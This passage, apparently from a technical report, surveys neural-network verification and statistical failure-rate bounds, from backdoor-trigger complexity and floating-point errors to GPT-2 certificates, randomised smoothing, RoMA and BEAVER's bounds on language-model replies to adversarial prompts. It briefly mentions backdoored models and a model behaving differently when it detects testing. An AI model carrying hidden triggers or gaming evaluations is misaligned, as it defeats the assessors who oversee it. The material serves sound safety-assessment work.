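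Questions about output range, local robustness, monotonicity, equivalence and non-interference all have this level of difficulty. So does the privacy question of whether an output narrows down the possible inputs enough to reveal the original, which an assessor might ask before a clinic publishes a model's outputs.

*Hidden triggers.* A hidden trigger, or backdoor, makes a model misbehave only on inputs known to whoever planted it. In an image classifier, for example, a small pattern in one corner could force a particular answer. The assessor then has to determine whether any pattern forces this answer on every image that carries it. The assessor can't confirm a suspect pattern quickly, because proving that it works on every image is itself a co-NP question. Ruling out one pattern also doesn't rule out the others.

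If the pattern is a black-and-white patch of three by three pixels in a known position, there are 2^9 = 512 possibilities, and an assessor could check each one with a verifier. In full colour there are about 10^65. Wurm proves that finding triggers made from a fixed list of values is complete for the next level of the polynomial hierarchy. Unless that hierarchy collapses, which few theorists expect, no method can settle every case with a manageable number of robustness checks.

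Practical detection tools often avoid the long list by letting the pattern's values vary continuously. Wurm shows that these tools are then solving a different problem. In the logic-based networks, 0.5 counts as neither true nor false, so a search that allows 0.5 can find a "trigger" in a clean network even though no real pattern could produce it. He suggests this may be why such tools sometimes report triggers that nobody planted.

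*Uncertain weights.* So far the weights have been fixed. But faults can flip bits in a computer's memory, and analog chips store weights only approximately, so an assessor might want a claim that holds for every set of weights within a small tolerance. With unknown weights, the formulas are no longer linear. Checking the claim becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem that nobody has placed at any level of the polynomial hierarchy.

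The difficulty arises even without ReLUs, in networks whose units just pass on their weighted sums, although linear programming solves the usual problems for these networks quickly when the weights are known. Tightening the tolerance doesn't remove the difficulty either. But Wurm's proof requires that some weights be used in more than one place, as they are in most image networks, and he leaves open the case where each weight is used only once.

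All these results concern the hardest networks of a given size, so they don't rule out quick answers for others. If the bounds show that no unit is undecided anywhere in X, the network is a single linear formula there, and a linear program can quickly settle any claim with a linear specification. Certified training tends to produce networks closer to this case. But Wurm cites a proof by Mojtaba Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption, adding a little random noise to every weight does not make exact verification fast on average, so the hard networks aren't just rare accidents. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that, for large networks, leading verifiers therefore usually give up completeness but remain sound.

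### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the program that runs the network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format has too few digits to store 100,000,001. So (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same weights.

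*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which computer arithmetic breaks monotonicity. The activation function SoftSign divides x by 1 + |x|. Over the real numbers, its output always rises with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives a lower output, about 0.93749994. A network with SoftSign units and no negative weights is monotone by the layer-by-layer argument given earlier, but the program that runs it may not be.

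The error in this example is tiny, but errors can build up over many operations. According to Manino and colleagues, the resulting differences are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that neural network verifiers produce.

One response is to verify the program itself with tools made for ordinary software. Manino and colleagues tried eight of these tools on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single activation functions to networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the pieces and an incorrect one on 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

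Alternatively, an assessor can leave a margin for rounding error. Suppose the output must not exceed 0.3, and the assessor can show that rounding never shifts it by more than 0.001. Then a proof over the real numbers that the output stays below 0.299 also shows that the program's output doesn't exceed 0.3. The rounding bound has to hold for the software and chip that will run the network, so the certificate needs to name both.

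Rounding also complicated judging at VNN-COMP. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that met the stated conditions only to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove the exact property while another found an input that violated only the loosened version, and in principle both could count as correct. In 2026, the input had to lie exactly within the stated limits, and the organisers ran it through the network with one fixed version of the software. If the output clearly violated the specification, the counterexample counted and any tool that had claimed a proof lost points. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample kept its points, but other tools were not penalised. The organisers acknowledge that borderline inputs could still give a different result with other software.

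### What researchers have proved about GPT-2

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is the language model that appears most often in this research. Its smallest version has 124 million parameters, about as many as VGG-16, but it is much harder to verify because it is a transformer. Each layer contains attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. A head computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying two lists of numbers, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses these to form a weighted average. Both lists depend on the text, so a verifier has to bound products of unknown quantities.

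Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed bounds for these products in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. For most of their tests, they certified that a head keeps giving its greatest weight to the same token throughout a small neighbourhood of one text. GPT-2 represents each token by an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, and within this neighbourhood every number for every token may change by up to a small amount ε.

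With ε at 0.001, they certified the property in 70.2% of first-layer cases. Attacks failed to break it in 72.7%, so the proofs covered nearly every case in which the property could be true. In the second layer, they certified 47.9% of cases, while 78.1% withstood attack. For a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, with ε at 0.0005, they certified 41.1% of second-layer cases, while 90.9% withstood attack. Each example on this model took about 45 minutes.

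These certificates can reveal differences that ordinary inspection misses. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that attend from the second mention of a name to the first. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with ε at 0.0005. They certified one head's behaviour in every sentence and the other's in only one. With ε at 0.002, they could not certify either head in any sentence.

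They also tried to certify, for 50 texts with ε at 0.002, that the model's most probable next token would stay the same. They succeeded for 45 texts when they compared that token only with the rest of the top 20 candidates, and for 20 texts when they compared it with the whole vocabulary of about 50,000.

The input set is the main weakness for anyone who wants a claim about text. The values of ε from 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3 to 7% of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour, so the set contains no other text, not even one with a single word replaced. The certificate shows that GPT-2's next token stays the same under small numerical disturbances, but it doesn't cover a patient's rephrased question. It also covers only one token, while a reply may contain hundreds.

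The results beyond the first layer also fall short of full proofs. The method replaces a stack of layers with a straight-line approximation and has to bound the resulting error. Zhang and colleagues estimate the largest error from samples and, for GPT-2's output, double it for safety. The true maximum may be larger than even the doubled estimate, though they describe the certificates as sound and their attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials. They also derive a fully proved limit on the error, but it is much looser.

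*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) instead verifies only the part of a model that performs one simple task, such as closing a quotation with the matching mark. In small models, Somani proved that this part does the same job as the whole model and that each of its connections is necessary. At the scale of GPT-2, he first had to alter the model. He started from a variant with simpler activation and attention rules, removed its normalisation steps after training and replaced the attention heads he kept with short programs. He concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". The resulting proof applies to the rebuilt model, not to the original.

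Work on larger models has begun. For example, the NeuralSAT team has proposed ZonoGPT, which extends the zonotope approach towards large GPT models. A proof for the clinic would have to cover every message a patient might type and every token of the reply, but none of the GPT-2 results covers more than one message.

### The gap between the specification and the wish

Even if verifiers could handle networks of any size, an assessor would still have to write down what to prove. The VNN-COMP benchmark safeNLP shows how much of the intended claim can be lost in this step. It concerns chatbots that must recognise certain messages, such as a user's question about whether they are talking to a machine. The proposers produced variants of each question with typing errors, changed words and paraphrases. An existing language model converted each variant into a list of numbers, 30 in the final version.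 The verifier must prove that a small classifier gives the right label to every point in the smallest box that contains all the variants of one question.

Even a correct proof about the classifier, which has only about 4,000 parameters, doesn't cover the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers. A user may also phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box the proof covers. The box contains points that correspond to no sentence, and may contain some that correspond to a sentence with a different meaning.

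The specification that is easiest to check is sometimes too strict to be useful. Wurm notes that almost any trained network will fail non-interference, often by a margin too small to matter. People want private information to have no appreciable effect. He formalises one version of this, in which the outputs for two groups of people must be close together. He can place it only at the same level of the hierarchy as questions about hidden triggers, and current verifiers aren't built for such questions.

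Nobody has a formula for "harmful". Instructions for opening a lock without a key help both a locked-out tenant and a burglar. The text is the same in both cases, so no test of the text alone can tell them apart. A list of forbidden words would miss cases and raise false alarms, as the search for registered names did.

Developers could train a second network to score outputs for harm and then prove that the score never exceeds a limit. VNN-COMP already includes a simpler proof of this type. One network generates pictures of a car at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance, and the verifier checks that the estimate agrees with the request. If both networks make the same mistake, the proof succeeds even though the car is at the wrong distance. A proof about a harm score would have the same weakness, and people would have to examine a sample of outputs to find out how often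 the score disagrees with human judgement.

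## Bounding a failure rate from a random sample

An assessor can sample the behaviour of a network of any size, because sampling only requires running it. For the clinic's model, the assessor draws messages at random from the operating distribution and has a grader mark each reply as a pass or a failure. The results support a rate claim, such as "at most 1 reply in 1,000 names a patient". The lowest rate the assessor can claim depends on the number of messages and on conditions that are easy to break without noticing.

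### A test with no failures

Suppose that n independent draws produce no failure. The true rate may still be above zero. A model that leaks a name once in 10,000 messages has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 messages without a leak. The assessor therefore works out how high the rate could be before a clean result became unlikely. A model that fails with probability p on each draw passes all n draws with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound, U, is the rate at which this probability is down to 5%:

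(1 − U)^n = 0.05, which gives U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so U is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, U is 0.0998%, which supports the claim "below 0.1%". *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same bound for false alarms by a detector of AI-written text and gives the minimum as 2,995 clean tests. Meeting the clinic's target of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

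A model whose true failure rate is exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests and being wrongly certified. A model that fails once in 10,000 messages, a tenth of the claimed limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least one of the tests.

Some common statistical methods don't work when there are no failures. The bootstrap, for example, estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed results. If every result is a pass, so is every new sample, and the interval has zero width, as *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out. The same paper gives a two-sided version of the bound, 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is about 3.7/n. For 3,000 tests with no failures that is 0.12%, so a certificate should state which version the assessor used.

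### When some tests fail

With x failures in n draws, the assessor can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which two statisticians published in 1934. Its one-sided upper bound is the rate at which x or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, k) · U^k · (1 − U)^(n−k) = 0.05, summed over k from 0 to x.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tests fail. When x is 0, only the first term remains and the formula reduces to the one above. One failure in 3,000 tests gives a bound of 0.158%, and two give 0.21%. With one failure, the assessor would have needed about 4,740 tests to claim a rate below 0.1%.

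According to *CORE-RL* (2026), the method reaches at least its stated confidence for every sample size and true failure rate. Formulas based on the bell curve are reliable only for large samples. However, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that the method's interval is often wider than necessary.

An assessor also has to say which source of randomness the interval covers. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) applied the interval to a single prompt, so only the random choice of tokens varied. They saw no harmful replies at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, where temperature is a setting that controls how often the program picks less probable tokens. The clinic needs a bound that also covers the choice of message.

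### Ways to break the bound

Suppose the assessor collects 3,000 replies by sending each of 100 messages 30 times. If the model's behaviour depends mostly on the message, the 30 replies to each message are nearly identical, so the sample counts as only about 100 independent draws and the bound is 2.95% instead of 0.1%. For intermediate cases, a rule of thumb from survey statistics is that n replies, with m per message and a correlation of ρ between replies to the same message, count as about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 3,000 replies to the equivalent of about 770 and raises the bound to 0.39%.

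Messages can also be related without being identical, such as 30 variants of one template. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, handles this with a bootstrap that resamples its 76 source tasks as whole groups. When no test has failed, however, the bootstrap can't give a useful bound, and the sample can't be used to estimate ρ either. Drawing a new message for every test is safer.

*Grader error.* If the grader misses a fifth of failures, a bound of 0.1% on the observed rate becomes a bound of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125% on the true rate. The assessor also has to estimate the miss rate. If the grader missed 10 of 50 planted leaks, the true miss rate could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence, which raises the bound to about 0.145%. Since either estimate could be wrong, the combined confidence is only 90%. Planted leaks may also be easier to spot than real ones. A grader that never recognises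 a patient's initials will miss that kind of leak however many messages the assessor samples.

An assessor who keeps testing until the result looks good is more likely to certify a false claim. For example, an assessor might plan 2,995 tests, see one failure and continue to 4,742, where a single failure still allows the claim, then go on to about 6,290 after a second failure. The formula is correct for each of these sample sizes, but a model with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% now has three chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 9.4%. The assessor can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance or by using a sequential method designed for repeated looks at the data.

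If an assessor tests 20 false claims independently, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Publishing only the claims that passed would be misleading, however carefully the assessor ran the tests. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 20, and each claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% then takes about 6,000 tests with no failures. A developer can cause the same problem by submitting one model repeatedly and not disclosing the failed attempts, so the certificate should state how many attempts came before it.

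The bound holds only for the distribution from which the test messages came. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 test messages (1%) were in a language other than English. Thirty clean results are compatible with a failure rate of 9.5% in that group. If such messages make up 10% of the clinic's real traffic, they alone could produce an overall failure rate of 0.95%. In general, if no kind of message is more than r times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most r times the bound. The assessor then needs evidence about r. Even if the test messages match real traffic perfectly, a model that behaves differently when it detects a test can still fail in use.

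Random sampling can miss the rare inputs that an attacker looks for. *QuantifyML* (2021) counted exactly how many slightly altered versions of handwritten-digit images a network classified correctly. For three of the digits, the estimate from sampling was 100%, while the exact count was 99.99%. The difference hardly matters for accidental changes, but an attacker needs only one misclassified image and can keep trying until they find it.

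### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours is far harder to demonstrate than 1 in 1,000. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of t hours without one is e^(−λt). This falls to 5% when t is about 3/λ, so demonstrating a rate of 10^−9 with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single system.

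Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar result by a Bayesian route. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it after each result. For an assessor who starts in complete ignorance and has watched a system run for T hours without failure, they calculated the probability that it will run for another t hours as

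T/(T + t).

When t equals T, this probability is one half. The assessor must therefore have already seen a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a billion more is about one in a million.

When testers fix faults as they find them, each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the system less, because testing tends to find the frequent faults first. In data from a command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure after the 40th failure and 70 times after the 130th. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

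In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli estimated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of 10^−9 in a ten-hour flight. The mean time to failure is then about 10^10 hours, so the first failure would take on average over a million years to appear in one copy of the system, or 114 years in 10,000 copies running together. They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, a million years of inputs can be tested in about 16 days.

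Language models are closer to this exception than flight controls are, because a developer can run many copies at once. Certifying a rate of at most one leak per billion messages takes 3 billion tests without a leak, and a developer might have enough computing time to run them. But the clinic receives only a million messages a year, so it would need 3,000 years to collect that many. A program could write the rest, but someone would have to show that its messages resemble what patients send, and a grader would have to mark 3 billion replies.

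Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made much the same point about ordinary software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper. Faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges the answers had become more important. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, since what can be shown depends on the system and the budget.

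Redundancy doesn't easily get around the limit either, because an input that one model fails on is more likely to be hard for another, even if the two were built separately. If each model fails on 1 input in 10,000, both fail together on 1 in 100 million if their failures are independent, but on 1 in 10,000 if they always fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments with separately written programs found a much smaller gain in reliability than independence would imply. To show that two models fail independently enough, an assessor would have to test them together for as long as any other system with the same target failure rate.

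### Adding evidence from before the test

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it. For example, the developer may have used a careful process, or similar systems may have worked well for years. The assessor can include this evidence in a Bayesian prior, but the resulting bound on the failure rate may depend heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by asking the assessor for only part of a prior, namely the probabilities for which there is strong evidence (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*). The method then considers every prior that agrees with those probabilities and reports the worst result.

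Say the assessor is 80% sure that the clinic's model fails at most once in 10,000 messages, has no view about the other 20%, and wants to certify a rate below 1 in 1,000. The worst prior puts the 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the 20% just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but hardest to disprove by testing. After n clean tests, the probability that the claim is true is at least

0.8 · 0.9999^n / (0.8 · 0.9999^n + 0.2 · 0.999^n).

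With this prior, the assessor reaches 95% after about 1,730 tests, compared with 2,995 without it. The result is also the kind of statement people usually want, because it gives a probability about this particular model. But an assessor who starts only 50% sure needs about 3,270 tests, more than the method without a prior requires.

The savings can be larger when testing is expensive. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. A study by RAND, a US research organisation, had found that supporting a claim about the fatality rate required 275 million miles without a fatality. In the paper's example, prior evidence reduced this to 69 million miles, but the advantage disappeared once the test miles included fatalities.

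A strong prior is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all of its n uses. Starting from ignorance, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten give 92%. Even this estimate assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, which is doubtful when each generation of models can do things the last one couldn't. Evidence from a different setting also adds limited confidence. In a numerical example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 200 failure-free driving scenarios in a new environment gave a confidence of 84.4%, and adding 1,000 from an earlier environment raised it only to 89.9%.

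An assessor can sometimes argue that a conventional program may contain no faults, which would make its failure rate zero. The longer the program runs without failing, the more credible this becomes. A language model that draws tokens at random from the full list can't be faultless in this sense, because every name has some chance of appearing. A small network with a proof, such as the vancomycin controller, is a better candidate.

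Doubts about independence can reverse the effect of testing. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a sceptical assessor who allows for the possibility that test results are correlated. As clean tests accumulate, this assessor's confidence rises and then falls towards zero, because a very long clean run is also what one would expect from tests that mostly repeat each other.

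A more modest approach is to certify a system only for the near future. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for a new aircraft type, which may make only about 1,000 test flights but eventually 100 million flights or more. The regulator needs enough confidence for the first six months with a small fleet, and experience from those months then helps justify the next six with a larger fleet. A clinic could similarly start with a few hundred patients. But the evidence accumulates only while the model stays the same, and developers often replace their models within months.

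### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can also support a guarantee for every input near a given one, with a small chance of error. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the best-known form of this method, randomised smoothing, in 2019. The operator makes many copies of an input and adds random noise to each, drawing the noise for every number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The operator then runs the network on each copy and takes the most common answer. The guarantee covers this voting procedure, known as the smoothed classifier, but not the original network.

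The assessor first uses a Clopper–Pearson lower bound to show that the winning answer has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every input within a distance of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

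The formula works because when the input moves slightly, the distribution of its noisy copies mostly overlaps the old one. If the input moves by a distance d, the probability of the winning answer can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, this probability is at least 75% at a distance of 0.3, but the lower bound falls to 50% at 0.64, where another answer could win.

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. Within a radius of 0.64, every number can change by almost 3/255 at once, so that radius covers all the images in the 2/255 sets from the verification competition. The assessor needs no access to the weights, and the size of the network affects only how much computation it takes to run.

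The radius grows slowly with the number of samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the 95% lower bound on p is 0.997 and the radius is 1.37. If all of a million copies do, the radius is 2.26. A larger σ also increases the radius, but it hides more of the image, so the network makes more mistakes.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a second network to remove the noise before classification. Exact verifiers can usually prove robustness only for networks far smaller than these.

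However, smoothing covers only the same narrow set of inputs as the proofs of local robustness. Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* objected that, in practice, inputs change because of rain, fog or someone altering the scene.

### The two-stage proposal and RoMA

Levy and Perl want to make statistical testing part of regulation. In the first stage of their proposal, a public authority fixes the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs. A statistical tool called RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) then checks whether the system meets that limit. Because the authority sets the limit first, a developer can't choose a convenient threshold after seeing the results, and anyone can repeat the test against the same published numbers.

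*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) describes a method meant to measure rare failures in image classifiers with few samples. The method generates up to a few thousand randomly changed copies of an image and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, it applies a mathematical transformation and checks again. If the scores pass, it fits a normal curve and calculates the probability that a score exceeds a chosen threshold. In one example, the scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above that average, which gives a robustness of about 96%.

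RoMA's gain in efficiency comes entirely from its assumption about the curve. Without that assumption, a thousand tests with no failures support only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%. To reach one in a billion, RoMA has to rely on the curve six standard deviations above the average, while the highest of 1,000 scores is typically only a little more than three above it.

Passing RoMA's normality check doesn't show that the normal curve holds beyond the sampled scores, although Levy and Katz write that the check guarantees the soundness of the result. Suppose a network's scores are perfectly normal except on 1 changed image in 100,000, where it assigns high confidence to a wrong label. A sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no such image, in which case the check would detect nothing unusual. RoMA could then report a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate is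 10,000 times higher.

The scores often fail even this check. In the 2021 experiments, fewer than 13% of images had normally distributed scores before the transformation. With the transformation, the method produced a result for 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) tried the method on two language models that classify sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one model and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation.

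Levy and colleagues also compared RoMA with an algorithm that computes the exact failure rate. It finished within 24 hours for six small networks:

| Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate |
|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% |
| 20.88% | 20.76% |
| 50.33% | 50.48% |
| 55.44% | 54.44% |
| 68.20% | 67.94% |
| 95.35% | 95.41% |

All six networks fail so often that simply counting failures in a sample of 1,000 would be about as accurate as Levy and Perl's method. These errors of at most one percentage point therefore don't confirm their claim that the method is accurate enough for critical systems. One percentage point is also ten million times the one-in-a-billion rate they want to certify. In four of the six cases the estimate was too low, so it can't serve as an upper bound without a margin.

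The ACAS Xu aircraft networks would have been a more relevant test, since RoMA estimated their failure rates at between about 1% and 3%. But the exact algorithm timed out on all five. Faster methods may make such a comparison possible. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) reports computing rigorous bounds in an average of 21 seconds for an easier ACAS Xu problem, in which only two inputs vary.

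When the scores aren't normal, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until they are, such as by testing synonyms instead of typing errors, and stating openly which inputs remain uncertified. The certificate would then not cover the typing errors that the clinic's patients make. Alternatively, they suggest testing every input in a small set. For the typing errors, an exhaustive test found robustness of 94.61% and 93.84% for the two models, close to RoMA's 94.44% and 93.94%, but the failure rates were again several percent.

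The worked example, presented as a proof of concept without measurements, is an automatic braking system with a limit of 10^−9 failures per hour. The procedure compares a probability per image with this hourly limit. At ten images a second, a probability of 10^−9 per image is 3.6 × 10^−5 failures an hour if every wrong image counts as a failure, which is 36,000 times the limit. The procedure combines results from many images using Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 2.3 × 10^18 images for a margin of 10^−9 at 99% confidence. The zero-failure bound would require 4.6 billion.

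The first stage of the proposal doesn't depend on RoMA. For the clinic, an authority could set a limit of 1 leak in 1,000 messages and name the stream of messages it applies to. An assessor could then check the limit with the Clopper–Pearson bound, which needs no assumption about the shape of the scores. To fail fewer good models, the authority could decide in advance to allow two failures in 6,300 messages. This supports the same claim, "below 0.1%", but a model that leaks once in 10,000 messages would pass 97% of the time, compared with 74% under a rule that allows no failures in 3,000 messages.

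## Rare failures and repeated attempts in language models

A model that fails once in a million messages has a 99.7% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure, but a popular service would run into the problem every day. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 2,500 times a day. The chance of at least one failure in n independent uses is

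1 − (1 − p)^n,

where p is the failure rate. For a rate of one in a billion and a billion uses, this comes to 63%. A single failure can be serious if the model is an agent, meaning that it acts on its own by running code or calling other programs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give the example of an agent that deletes a production database.

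Ordinary sampling would need about 3 billion tests without a failure to certify a failure rate of at most one in a billion, but it doesn't use the model's next-token probabilities. Anyone who can read these can calculate how likely a particular reply is without waiting for it to appear. If the three tokens of a short reply have probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the model gives that reply on average once in a million times, and calculating this takes only a few runs of the network.

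### Proven bounds for one prompt

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use these probabilities to bound the chance that a model's reply to a given prompt is acceptable. Their program, also called BEAVER, builds a tree of possible replies, starting from an empty one, and repeats the following steps:

1. Among the texts that are still unresolved, choose the most probable.
2. If the text is unfinished, run the model once and add a branch for every possible next token, with its probability.
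3. If the text is a finished reply, have the grader mark it as acceptable or violating.
4. Read off the bounds. The lower bound is the total probability of the acceptable replies, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the violating ones.

Suppose someone asks the clinic's model who had the nine o'clock appointment. In this simplified example, the reply can begin only with "Sorry" (probability 0.75) or a patient's full name, treated as one token (0.25). Nothing the model adds later can withdraw a name, so BEAVER can count that branch as violating at once, which lowers the upper bound on the chance of an acceptable reply from 1 to 0.75. BEAVER then expands "Sorry". The model stops there with probability 0.8, so the finished reply "Sorry", which the grader accepts, has probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. The remaining 0.15 belongs to longer replies that start with "Sorry" and may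 still give a name. The chance of an acceptable reply is therefore between 0.60 and 0.75, and the chance of a leak is between 25% and 40%.

These bounds need no confidence level, because the procedure involves no random sampling. They hold whenever the assessor stops, and anyone with the weights and the grader can recompute them. The search order is also the most efficient. A text can't be more probable than its own beginning, so resolving every text with a probability above, say, 0.001 requires expanding every unfinished text above that level, and BEAVER expands only those.

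Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters, far more than the exact verifiers in the yearly competition can handle. The three tasks checked whether a model would write toxic text, complete code with a known type of security flaw, or give out email addresses from the archives of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. Each of the 300 prompts per task combined a request with instructions meant to make the model misbehave. The team called a prompt "safe" if BEAVER proved that at least 90% of the probability lay on acceptable replies, "risky" if it proved the opposite, and "open" otherwise. For toxicity, the results were:

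| Model | Safe | Risky | Open | Average bounds on acceptable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 142 | 54 | 104 | 68% to 91% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1 | 281 | 18 | 3% to 32% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 | 262 | 38 | 0.4% to 39% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74 | 93 | 133 | 57% to 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 279 | 20 | 2% to 24% |

Prompts took about two minutes each on average. The bounds are tight enough to detect a model that misbehaves often, but much too wide for the clinic's purpose, because even a "safe" prompt may produce toxic text one time in ten.

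To certify a leak rate below 1 in 1,000, BEAVER would have to grade acceptable replies that together hold more than 99.9% of the probability. This is feasible if the model nearly always gives one of a few short replies. In open-ended writing, the probability is spread over too many texts. If the most likely token has a probability of 90% at every step, the most likely 32-token reply has a probability of 0.9^32, or 3.4%. The experiments stopped at 32 tokens, and at 16 for the email addresses. To save memory, they also cut off the least likely tokens at each step and counted them as unresolved, so the upper and lower bounds remain valid but can never meet.

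Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a sampling method that also allows no error. This method draws replies at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. With the same budget, it identified 52 risky toxicity prompts for Gemma, while BEAVER identified 281. One reason is that repeated replies use as much of the budget as new ones but add nothing to the total.

An assessor who accepts a 5% chance of error can instead sample replies. By the zero-failure bound, 29 clean replies are enough to conclude that a prompt's failure rate is below 10%. Generating 29 replies of 32 tokens each takes at most 928 runs of the network. BEAVER needed between 447 and 595 runs per toxicity prompt on average for four of the models, so its saving is modest. A proof has a clearer advantage when there are many prompts. If the assessor tests 300 unsafe prompts separately, each with a 5% chance of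 passing, about 15 may pass by luck, while BEAVER would pass none.

The guarantee requires access to the model's full next-token probabilities, which most commercial services don't reveal. The bounds apply only to replies up to the length limit, sampled at a temperature of 1 without filtering or changing the probabilities. They also depend on the grader, which for toxicity was another neural network.

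Models that reason before they answer are harder to assess because the reasoning is too long to enumerate. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and then bounded the answer that follows each sample. When the reasoning contained draft code that passed the security check, BEAVER showed that the answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another, which an assessor who read only the reasoning would have missed.

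### From one prompt to many

A certificate for one prompt is of little use to a clinic that receives a million different messages. Wadhwa and colleagues extend their method, BEAVER, to a whole collection of prompts. They draw prompts at random, run BEAVER on each, and use the number of risky ones to calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the proportion of risky prompts in the collection. The result for each sampled prompt is still a proof, and only the step from the sample to the whole collection is statistical.

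With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the email test's collection were risky for every model, meaning that they made the model reveal an Enron address more than 10% of the time. In the code test, the corresponding figure was at least 27% for every model and at least 46% for Llama.

These are lower limits on the risk, because the team counted every open prompt as not risky. A safety certificate needs an upper limit, so the assessor would have to count open prompts as unsafe. For Qwen3-4B, 142 of the 300 toxicity prompts were safe, so the assessor could certify with 95% confidence only that at least about 42% of such prompts produce toxic text no more than one time in ten.

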